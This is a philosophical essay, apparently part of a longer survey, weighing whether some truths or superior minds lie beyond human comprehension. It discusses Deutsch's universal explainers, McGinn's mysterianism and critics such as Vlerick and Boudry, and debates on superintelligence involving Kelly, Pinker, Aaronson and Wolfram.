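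But programmers combined universal computers with planning methods decades ago, and the results weren't very intelligent. AIXI, a theoretically ideal planner, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions, but practical approximations of it have not performed exceptionally well. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving programs better concepts and shortcuts, which accumulate gradually, with no obvious point at which a mind has them all.

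Many readers of Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away thinking that the secret of intelligence had to do with self-reference. Aaronson writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) that he was one of them. He now points out that AIs outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, though nobody had to build self-reference into them. Their ability to talk about themselves appeared as a by-product. This removes one of the more interesting suggestions about where a threshold might be, but there could still be one.

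### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch rejects Rees's suggestion outright. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he quotes the remark that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, and answers "that cannot be so". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If we lack only speed or memory, computers and paper can supply what we lack.
2. In the range of things they can compute, our brains and computers are already universal.
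3. If we still could not understand something, that would mean the world is not explicable.
4. To say that the world is not explicable is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and just as arbitrary.
5. So people can understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch calls a being that can do this a universal explainer. He values good explanations, which *Book Review*, a summary of his book, describes as accounting for the observations "while being hard to vary". The Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone had to spend part of every year in the underworld. A storyteller could replace her with another god who leaves for another reason, and the myth would account for winter equally well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is much harder to alter. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, which the myth gives us no reason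 to expect.

In his essay on artificial general intelligence, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch treats the ability to create new explanations as what makes something a person. He denies that apes have any of this ability. Gorillas learn useful behaviours from each other, but in his view they never understand what the behaviours are for. He therefore concludes that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

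### New parts for the brain

Rees might say that Deutsch has overlooked specialised hardware. The aliens' brains might have a part adapted to concepts beyond quantum mechanics, and no amount of speed or memory would make up for our lack of it. Deutsch answered this objection in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that any such part must communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send could do the same job. A person with the device would then have the concepts.

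That is a good argument that brains contain no magic ingredient, but it makes Deutsch's claim much weaker than it first appears. His book mentions pencil and paper, and quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, but using a pencil doesn't require altering the brain. If we could follow the aliens' physics only after surgeons had given us a copy of part of an alien's brain, then Rees was right about humans as they are now.

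Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to it at the level of individual neurons. He guessed that an ape has enough memory, since people use only a small part of their own knowledge at any one time. But the ape couldn't make these changes by studying, so on Deutsch's account a creature can have adequate hardware and still never understand what the people around it are saying. We could be in the same position, with brains that could run a superior mind's software but no way to acquire that software by learning. Deutsch has to show that our software is already as general as software can be, and neither of his points about hardware shows this.

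### Explicable to whom?

The word "explicable" can mean that someone could explain a thing or that we could. Rees suggested, at least as he put it in 2014, that a post-human intellect might understand what we can't. In that case, the world would be explicable, but not to us. Deutsch treats this as "just another claim that the world is not explicable", which follows only if we can explain everything that anyone can, and that is the conclusion he is trying to reach.

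A philosophical chimpanzee could make the same argument. It could say that more speed and memory would fix any difficulty chimpanzees have, and that a realm only superchimpanzees could explain would be no better than a myth. It would be wrong, because people understand quantum theory and chimpanzees can't. Deutsch replies that no chimpanzee could make this argument, because chimpanzees can't explain anything. In his view, a species goes in one jump from explaining nothing to being able to explain anything that can be explained.

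Patel tested this with the example of a cat that wants to open a door. It climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. Patel thought this looked like a limited form of creativity, and that if creativity can be limited, ours might be too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a highly sophisticated program that lets it deal with situations it has never met, such as a new arrangement of branches. He doesn't count this as creativity, because another cat with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He said that telling each other a scary story round a campfire takes far less sophisticated programming, yet no animal can do it.

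Deutsch may be right about cats, but he can attribute almost anything an animal does, short of telling a story, to a clever program in its genes. By his own standard that is a weakness, because an explanation that fits nearly any behaviour is easy to vary. He says, for example, that a dog stuck in a bush has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. Yet in experiments where a V-shaped fence separates a dog from some food, many dogs manage to reach the food by first walking away from it, especially after watching a person do so. Deutsch could say that evolution gave dogs a program for fences and not for bushes, but then it is hard to see which result would have counted against him.

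In *The Beginning of Infinity* he is more cautious about claiming a single jump. He allows that there could conceivably be other levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, but "tentatively" assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it is too weak to support the statement that Rees's suggestion "cannot be so".

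### Unreachable explanations and Greek gods

Deutsch could accept all this and still object that beliefs about unreachable explanations are arbitrary. He asks why we ever bothered to give up the myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons if we are going to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain.

One difference is that a superior mind could show results. Suppose some aliens predict every major earthquake a month in advance for fifty years. They spend the same fifty years trying to teach us how, but our seismologists still can't predict a single one by themselves. No myth has a record like that, and we could reasonably conclude that the aliens understood something about earthquakes that we didn't.

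Deutsch might then ask what we gain by saying that we *can't* understand it, when we have only observed that we *don't*. The stronger statement predicts that further teaching will also fail. Each further year of failure would support it a little, and one successful student would refute it, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that the myth is. But the support would be weak, because our failure could have other explanations. The aliens might be terrible teachers, or they might be reading their predictions off an enormous table, with no idea behind it for anyone to grasp. In any particular case, Deutsch would have good reasons to tell the seismologists to keep trying, but those reasons don't show that they would eventually succeed in every case.

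He also told Patel that a theory that something is impossible only makes sense with an explanation of why. The science journalist John Horgan offers one in his Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, where he calls Rees's view more scientific than Deutsch's. Horgan writes that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. This explains why we have no guarantee of understanding everything, but it doesn't explain which ideas are out of reach or what would stop us from learning them, so it falls short of what Deutsch asks for.

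But Deutsch's own theory should meet the same standard. It needs to explain how a brain that evolved for foraging became able to understand anything that can be understood, and he admits in his 2012 essay that nobody is close to knowing how brains do what they do.

Horgan also argues from quantum mechanics, which he thinks physicists accept because it works, although most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle that seems to follow one path actually follows all the possible paths, in different universes. Horgan replies that "vanishingly few" physicists find this compelling, and doubts that something can be an explanation if it persuades hardly anyone. He exaggerates, since about 15% of the physicists in *Nature*'s 2025 survey chose many worlds. The number of physicists persuaded is also the wrong test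 of whether people can understand quantum mechanics, because if many worlds is true and Deutsch understands it, then at least one person does.

### No theorem about understanding

Deutsch denies that he or Turing proved that humans can understand everything, though people sometimes speak as if one of them had. In Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, he said he had proved that if quantum theory is true, then so is the physical version of Turing's conjecture, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He said nobody can prove anything comparable about general intelligence yet, because "you can't prove something about something that you can't define".

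Turing could prove that universal machines exist because he had an exact definition of a computing machine and a way to write down any machine so that another could read it. A similar proof that people can understand anything that can be understood would need a definition of an explainer, which nobody has yet produced. It would also need a way to express anything that one explainer understands, and it would have to show that a human who received this would then understand it too.

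Deutsch doesn't think this matters much. He regards all knowledge as conjecture, including mathematics, and thinks we should settle such questions by argument. His best positive argument in the conversation with Ravikant compares thinking with evolution. Evolution can reach a new design only by small changes, and the animal has to survive at every stage. It never produced a system for deflecting asteroids because strikes come once in millions of years and half a system would be useless. A person can go straight to a new idea and then criticise it. An aeronautical engineer, for example, can consider making wings out of paper without having to fly on them.

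So human thought isn't subject to one serious limit on evolution, which is a good reason to expect it to go much further than evolution does. Deutsch makes a stronger claim, that "we can get to any idea". Just as a helicopter can cross canyons that stop a walker but still can't reach everywhere, human thought might be stopped by a gap of another kind, and we would need a further reason to rule that out.

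Deutsch does accept limits that have been proved, such as the fact that no step-by-step procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. When Patel asked what could falsify the view that every interesting problem is soluble, Deutsch raised the possibility that the laws of physics contain a function that no such procedure can compute. Physicists could name the function, include it in their equations and study its properties, even if they couldn't work out its values. According to Deutsch, this would limit their predictions but not their understanding. A being that could somehow look up the values would know facts that we could never calculate, but Deutsch could still say that it understood the laws no better than we do.

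### Deutsch on recent AI

Deutsch's theory implies that a machine could be a universal explainer, with the same range of understanding as people. In 2012 he wrote that the attempt to build one had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, from September 2025, he still described AI as enhancing human intelligence without replacing it. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", so he evidently remained unconvinced by that paradigm.

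The mathematical results of that autumn don't settle whether Deutsch is right about comprehension, because his view is consistent with them whether or not the models that produced them are explainers. If the models aren't explainers, then a machine can prove a great deal without explaining anything, and people can still look for the explanations. If they are, Deutsch would expect people to be able to understand anything the models understand. He made a similar point to Patel, calling his belief that all interesting problems are soluble a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

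The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports an exchange between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked whether Deutsch would consider a future model, GPT-8, generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He holds that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences because we can tell the story of how they came to their ideas.

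Some mathematicians have also begun to emphasize human choice. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026) urges his colleagues to ask what they want to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it. Aaronson introduces the post by describing the ability to decide which mathematics is interesting as a "final stronghold" for human mathematicians. But people can choose a problem without being able to understand its solution.

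Altman's test has a similar gap. To pass it, GPT-8 would have to explain its reasoning in a way Deutsch could follow. A model that solved quantum gravity by reasoning no human could follow would fail, even if every prediction of its theory came true.

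## The view that some truths are closed to the human mind

Deutsch thinks people can explain anything that anyone can explain. McGinn thinks consciousness is a counterexample. Brains make it feel like something to see red or have a toothache, and he thinks there is an ordinary scientific explanation of how they do this, but that no human being will ever understand it.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who rejects this position, named it "new mysterianism". The old mysterians thought the mind was supernatural, whereas the new ones think it is natural, like digestion, and baffles us because of a limit in our own minds.

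### Closed to one type of mind

McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* gives the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so something closed to rats may be open to monkeys. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably can't grasp what they are.

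A mind can notice a problem and still be unable to understand the answer. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when it gets hotter. But it could never understand why, because it has never perceived a molecule and so could not think of one. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness.

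Some permanent gaps in our knowledge are not cases of closure. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out that no being in our location, however clever, could observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe. They also exclude truths that people never discover merely because they run out of time or interest.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

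McGinn first argues that the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that accounts for consciousness. Brain states cause conscious states, and he doesn't accept that this is a brute fact or a miracle. He compares it to the origin of life from lifeless matter, which we expect to have a natural explanation whether or not anyone finds it.

People could look for P in their own experience or in the brain. Introspection tells someone what her pain feels like but not how her brain produces it, and McGinn doesn't think introspecting for longer or analysing the concept of pain would tell her. Few people would disagree with him.

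McGinn adds an argument about bats, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Bats find their way by echolocation, and we can't conceive what that is like, just as someone blind from birth can't conceive of seeing red. A complete theory of consciousness would explain bats' experiences too, and McGinn thinks nobody could understand that part of it without grasping what those experiences are like. He concludes that we can't have the complete theory. Even if he is right, we could still have a theory of human consciousness. His argument also depends on the assumption that explaining an experience requires knowing what it is like, which many philosophers would deny.

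That leaves the brain. A surgeon who looks at a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture, but not what the patient is experiencing. McGinn argues that nothing else she could perceive there would help explain consciousness, because we perceive things as laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to make consciousness less puzzling. He asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

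But scientists often infer the existence of things they can't perceive. McGinn replies with what he calls a principle of homogeneity. People arrived at the concept of a molecule by thinking of ordinary objects and imagining much smaller ones. More generally, he argues, scientists explaining physical observations introduce only what those observations require, which is always something else physical. We don't observe consciousness when we observe the brain, so explaining those observations will never require P.

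This argument has the same form as the parity proof about the Rubik's Cube, in which no single turn changes the parity, so no series of turns does. McGinn claims that each inference from physical observations leads to more physical concepts, so no series of inferences will lead to P.

However, we don't have a complete list of the ways people can form concepts, as we do for the turns a Cube allows. The amplitudes of quantum mechanics aren't small versions of anything physicists had seen. They do explain physical observations, so McGinn could drop the claim about imagining smaller objects and keep the more general one. But even the general claim covers only people who study the brain by itself. Researchers who study consciousness also ask their subjects what they are experiencing, and look for a theory that fits both the brain scans and the answers. The weakest part of McGinn's argument is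 that he gives no separate argument that such a theory could never include P, even though he accepts that people can recognise connections between things they know about through different faculties.

On Colin McGinn's view, the way the brain produces consciousness is no more remarkable than the way the liver produces bile, and it seems miraculous to us only because we can't form the concept that would explain it.

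### Chomsky on problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In the interview *Idan Landau and Noam Chomsky on Skepticism* (2020), he says the distinction first appeared in print in a 1976 essay. For example, how parents pass on their traits was a problem, and Francis Crick and James Watson supplied much of the answer in 1953 when they discovered the structure of DNA.

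Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says mysterianism should be called "truism". Genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. An animal without such constraints would develop into a shapeless blob, so the structure that gives a creature its abilities also limits them. Chomsky expects the same to be true of minds. Rats can't learn a maze that requires them to turn at prime-numbered junctions, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He adds that what is a mystery to one species may not be one to another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

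It may be a truism that a mind with a definite structure has some limits, but it doesn't follow that other minds lack those limits. Minsky's universal machine has a very simple structure, and the only functions it can't compute are ones that no other computer can compute either. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals might be like adding machines, with rigid limits, while people are more like universal computers. Nobody has shown that people are like universal computers, but because they might be, Chomsky's conclusion doesn't follow from biology alone.

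Chomsky also argues from history. Scientists in the early seventeenth century thought they understood something when they could explain it by parts pushing on each other, as in a clock. Isaac Newton's gravity acts across empty space without anything touching, and Newton himself called it "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. According to Chomsky, nobody ever solved this difficulty, and physicists stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. He suggests that scientists may eventually set aside the problem of consciousness too, as they did with motion, the "hard problem" of the seventeenth century.

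But Newton had a law of gravity and could calculate orbits with it, even though he lacked an intuitive understanding of gravity. Einstein's theory later did away with instant action across empty space, but it didn't bring back explanations in which parts push on each other. If consciousness turns out to be a mystery like gravity, people will have an excellent theory of it that doesn't make intuitive sense to them.

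### Fodor and Nagel

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), one that applies to any mind and doesn't depend on evolution. He argued that any mind must have some built-in structure, because things without it, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything. That structure must constrain which beliefs the mind can have. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", a phrase that Boudry and colleagues quote.

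In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) objects that Fodor confuses a way of representing things with the things themselves. Suppose one creature identifies points on a map by their coordinates. Another divides the map into squares, then divides the square containing the point into smaller squares, and so on. Each might be unable to think in the other's way, yet both can pick out any point as precisely as they like. So there can be thoughts we can't have even if there is nothing in the world we can't think about. Vlerick claims this shows only that Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow, not that our minds are open to everything.

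Fodor also held his view because he thought that all our basic concepts are innate and that we form new ones only by combining them. He saw no guarantee that the possible combinations include the concepts a true science needs. Vlerick finds this theory of concepts implausible, because it implies that Aristotle was born with all the basic concepts needed to form the concepts of protons and computers.

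In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replies to philosophers, including Davidson, who doubted that it makes sense to talk about things we could never conceive of. He imagines a species whose adults all have the minds of nine-year-olds. One of them, a philosopher, suggests that there may be truths none of them could ever understand. He would be right, since we understand some of those truths, and the others would be wrong to call his suggestion meaningless. Nagel points out that some higher beings could be related to us as we are to this species.

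This is a good reply to anyone who says the idea makes no sense, but it doesn't show that higher beings are possible. Nagel is more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness. He speculated that we might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that would make sense even to those who can't have them.

### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn has confused a lack of intuitive understanding with a lack of representational access, which would mean that we can't find the true theory at all. They distinguish four possible situations:

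| Can people find the true theory? | Can they make intuitive sense of it? | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | How blood circulates |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics |
| No | No, even if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | They make sense of a false theory instead | Belief in an immaterial soul, if McGinn is right |

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks the possibility that we could have an accurate theory that doesn't make sense to us. He concludes that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is that the subject bewilders us. They think he misses this possibility because "understanding" can mean either having an accurate account of something or feeling that the account makes sense. Quantum mechanics shows that people can have the first without the second. A physicist can use Schrödinger's equation to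 predict what an electron will do without being able to picture a particle in two places at once.

They also suspect that the problem may be confused. Asking how matter gives rise to mind might be like asking how an immortal soul gets into a body. If so, there is no answer, and our failure to find one is not evidence of a limit on the human mind.

Their main criticism works well against part of McGinn's argument. When he asks readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery, he is testing what makes sense to them, and quantum mechanics would have failed that test in 1920. But the principle of homogeneity concerns which concepts people can form, regardless of whether those concepts make sense to them.

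McGinn also considered the second row in 1989. He discusses the suggestion that we might know P and still be baffled, because we know about brains through our senses and about experiences through introspection. He asks whether we would still be baffled if God gave us P "on a plate", and thinks we would not. So in his view, we lack the theory itself. He may be too confident that P would end our bafflement, since physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century and many of them still find it baffling.

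Quantum mechanics also can't show that a theory of consciousness is within reach. Physicists in the 1920s had precise measurements of the light that hydrogen gives off, so they could tell when a strange new theory was right. But researchers don't agree on what result would confirm a theory of how the brain produces experience.

### Swamps, walls and new tools

Mysterians tend to write as if science will one day hit a wall. In the 2020 paper *The end of science?*, Vlerick, Boudry and the physicist Taner Edis suggest that reaching our limits would feel more like sinking into a swamp. Each step would take more effort than the last, but none would become impossible.

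Boudry and colleagues argue that mysterians judge us by what a single brain can do without tools or other people. McGinn compares solving philosophical problems to flying, which our bodies aren't built for. Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes.

Tools for thinking, including comparisons, can build on one another. Newton asked readers to imagine a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it keeps falling round the Earth. This made it easier to see how a planet stays in orbit. Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system to explain the atom, with electrons in place of planets. Physics students still learn his model before learning what is wrong with it. Boudry and colleagues see no obvious end to this process of building new tools on old ones.

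They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved spacetime, because nothing in their environment had prepared them for it. The report would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since then.

On this view, a superior mind would be better than ours at making progress as discoveries get harder, but the difference would be one of degree. In practice, increasing difficulty can stop people as effectively as an absolute limit. If each discovery took twice as much effort as the one before, the thirty-first would take about a billion times as much as the first. Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories might eventually become too hard for anyone to grasp intuitively.

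They also say that anyone who calls something a mystery has to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to an answer. To show this for consciousness, McGinn would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match. But McGinn himself says that nobody can know what consciousness is.

Mathematicians have met demands of this kind. An unmarked ruler and compass allow endlessly many constructions, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none of them can divide every angle into three equal parts. So tools with endless uses can still be unable to do a particular job. But someone with a compass and a ruler with two marks on it can divide any angle into three equal parts. McGinn needs a proof that covers every tool people might ever invent, not just a particular set.

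Anyone who says that we will never understand some particular thing has that burden. Someone who says only that there may be such things does not. Deutsch says there are none, so he has an equally heavy burden of his own. Boudry and colleagues avoid both burdens by saying that nobody can rule out a permanent limit.

### Replies on McGinn's behalf

Pakize Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, argues that representational access is not enough to count as knowing the answer. Many people own books that explain scientific theories they have never understood. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read Newton's physics aloud and even memorise it. If that counts as access, it isn't the kind McGinn says we lack. Real access would require understanding how the parts of a theory support one another and how they explain the facts.

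This is a fair objection to Vlerick and Boudry's definition, which requires little more than an accurate and coherent set of statements about the subject. But physicists, unlike the seven-year-old, can derive one part of quantum mechanics from another, apply it to new cases and spot mistakes, so they see how the parts support one another. Many of them still lack a sense of why the world should be like that. The example of the child shows that understanding requires seeing these connections, but not that it requires this further sense of why.

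Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu also questions the fourth row of the table. Vlerick and Boudry mention Aristotle's physics as a false theory that once made perfect sense to people. But people were always capable of understanding the true theory of motion, so the example doesn't show that a false theory can satisfy people when they can't understand the true one. No theory of consciousness has satisfied people the way Aristotle's physics did. McGinn would expect that, but so would anyone who thinks the research is at an early stage.

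Another dispute is about whether McGinn contradicts himself. The philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking the explanation of consciousness is closed to us don't fit his claim that the explanation is natural. Işıkgil, in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that there is no contradiction. In his blog post *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn explains how someone can have beliefs about a thing without being able to conceive of all its properties. An ape can see the Sun and have beliefs about it without being able to think of it as the centre of the solar system. In the same way, we can refer to whatever in the brain produces consciousness.

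So McGinn can talk about P without contradiction. But to argue that we could never discover it, he has to say something about what P is like, for example that it isn't spatial. The less P resembles any property science has found, the less clear it is what he means by calling it natural.

McGinn's later remarks mostly restate his view. In *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn reports that McGinn now says consciousness "isn't really that hard". McGinn thinks consciousness must be simpler than language, because simple animals were conscious long before anything had language, and that it seems harder only because we have a blind spot. He calls the mystery "boring, considered objectively".

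A thing can evolve early and still be complicated, though. Bacteria made proteins with ribosomes long before animals existed, and biologists didn't work out the ribosome's detailed structure until 2000. Even if consciousness is simple, we may have failed to explain it so far because the explanation is closed to us or just because we haven't thought of it yet.

Vlerick and Boudry complained that McGinn showed no interest in neurons. In 2024 McGinn urged philosophers to look steadily at axons and dendrites, the fibres that connect neurons. He found nothing reddish about them and concluded, in a passage Kuhn quotes, that there "seems to be no connection at all" between them and seeing red. He still relies partly on how things seem to us, which Vlerick and Boudry objected to.

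The mysterians' most modest claim, that human minds may be closed to some truths, holds up best, and Boudry and colleagues agree with it. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel objected to an argument for even this possibility, and *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) replies to him. The mysterians also claim that any mind with a definite structure must be closed to something that another mind could grasp. This claim doesn't hold up, because universal machines are a counterexample to the reasoning behind it. McGinn's claim about consciousness could still be true, but he hasn't established his premise about how people form concepts.

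### Open to a superior mind

Even if McGinn is right that humans can't grasp the explanation of consciousness, it doesn't follow that some other mind could. He distinguishes relative closure, where some minds can solve a problem that others can't, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can solve it. Arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos, since humans can do it.

He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness and says he wouldn't be surprised if it were absolute. If every mind has to form its concepts from perception and introspection, none can understand how it depends on its own body. The only exception he can imagine is a mind that thinks about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on either faculty. He suggests that God's mind might be like this.

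Such a mind would be very different from ours, but it needn't be cleverer in the usual sense. McGinn says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help. Our descendants won't solve the problem if they form their concepts as we do, however big their frontal lobes become. A quality superintelligence built on the same plan as a human mind might therefore be as baffled as we are.

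A mind can also have access to something we lack without being superior to ours. If McGinn is right about bats, a bat has experiences that no human can conceive of, but nobody thinks bats are our intellectual superiors. Fodor's argument applies to every mind, so if it worked, there would also be truths that superior minds could not grasp, possibly including some that we can.

To get from mysterianism to a mind beyond human comprehension, one would have to add that some possible mind can grasp the truth that is closed to us, that this mind is superior to ours in general and not just different, and that it can't teach us that truth. McGinn's definition already guarantees the last point, because a mind that could learn the concept from a teacher wouldn't be closed to it. Nagel's nine-year-olds illustrate such a situation, but only because he stipulates that their minds can't develop further.

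Vlerick (2017), a critic of mysterianism, comes closer than McGinn to accepting incomprehensible minds. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, he allows that alien scientists might describe the world in ways we could never understand, but denies that this would put any part of the world beyond our reach. Human physicists might have their own theory that made all the same predictions. The aliens would then have thoughts no human could follow, but they wouldn't necessarily know anything about the world that we didn't.

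## The views that the question is badly put or makes no practical difference

Vlerick's alien scientists would think differently from us without necessarily knowing more. Some writers suspect that we can't say more than this about any mind, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that one mind can have more of than another. Others accept that minds could be superior to ours, but doubt that it matters in practice whether they would differ from us in kind or only in degree.

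### Kelly's squirrel

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), criticises charts that show intelligence as a line running from small animals through geniuses to machines. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a line. He says a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do unaided, even though squirrels are dim in most other respects. Kelly thinks every mind is a bundle of separate abilities like this one, so he calls "smarter than humans" "a meaningless concept".

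He also argues that every design involves trade-offs. After two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same to be true of mental tasks. But trade-offs limit only what a designer can do with fixed resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used a million times as much power could be worse at each task than a machine specialised for it and still be better than a person at all of them.

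Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, support a similar view with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning does better than any other. Suppose the task is to guess the third digit in a sequence of three 0s and 1s after seeing the first two. One method always guesses that the third digit will match the second, and another always guesses that it won't. Over all eight sequences, each method is right four times. One method can do better than the other only if some sequences are more common and it suits those sequences. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to our ancestors, and that it feels general because we can't see our blind spots.

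Yann LeCun, one of the four authors, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply of Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he thinks brains are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people don't have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

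That fraction is tiny for every finite mind. With only nine yes-or-no facts to go on, there are 2<sup>512</sup> rules for deciding yes or no, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, so the shortest way to state one is to list about 512 answers. No mind could understand such a rule better than by looking up its answers. The vast number of problems we can't handle is therefore poor evidence that another mind could grasp ideas we couldn't.

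Someone can reject general intelligence without rejecting superhuman machines. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do things people can't.

### A faster Einstein

In a debate published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, the same basketball strategy is intelligent if a player wants to win and stupid if he wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that we should expect better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

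Aaronson admitted he couldn't define superintelligence, but he thought he could describe something almost anyone would call superintelligent. Suppose a computer simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. If it starts with the physics of 1904, it discovers special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it has had a thousand years to think. Aaronson then added equally fast copies of von Neumann, Ramanujan and Jane Austen.

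Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs. He also thought that running faster would help less than Aaronson supposed, because experiments would still take as long and the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra binary digit in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a mind that searches a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten digits longer in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Pinker concluded that scientific progress depends on searching in the right places, which takes quality as well as speed.

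Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The simulation already has Einstein's talent for searching in the right places, and the speed is added to that. This seems right, so the word "superintelligent" has at least one clear use. But Aaronson's example isn't a mind beyond human comprehension, and he imagined that the original humans would spend their time understanding and carrying out the machines' ideas. Pinker's reply is more useful to people who believe in such minds. If some minds search much better than others, and speed can't make up for the difference, then there might be minds that search better than ours in the same way.

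In a second round, which Aaronson posted as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, using a different technology for each, and no single physiology called "superpower" produces both abilities. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult sums, yet the general-purpose computer now does all of these.

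Aaronson also suggested a more demanding definition, on which a superintelligence would exceed John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an example when we saw one, but a superintelligence of this kind might be difficult to recognise. Von Neumann's colleagues knew how good he was because they could follow much of his work. If we couldn't follow a mind's ideas at all, we would have to judge it by its results.

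### Wolfram's thinking weather

The physicist Stephen Wolfram bases his view on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system.

One of his favourite examples is rule 30, which starts with a row of cells, each black or white. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour is black. Otherwise, it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern so irregular that it works well as a source of random numbers. Nobody knows a general way to predict the pattern without working through the steps.

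In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), Wolfram applies his principle of computational equivalence to minds. He argues that the swirling gas of Jupiter's Great Red Spot performs computations as sophisticated as a human brain's, and so counts it as an alien intelligence. By this standard, the weather is as sophisticated as our minds, and no mind can be more sophisticated than either. Wolfram thinks this equivalence makes it possible in theory to translate between any two such systems, but he doubts that we can do it in practice.

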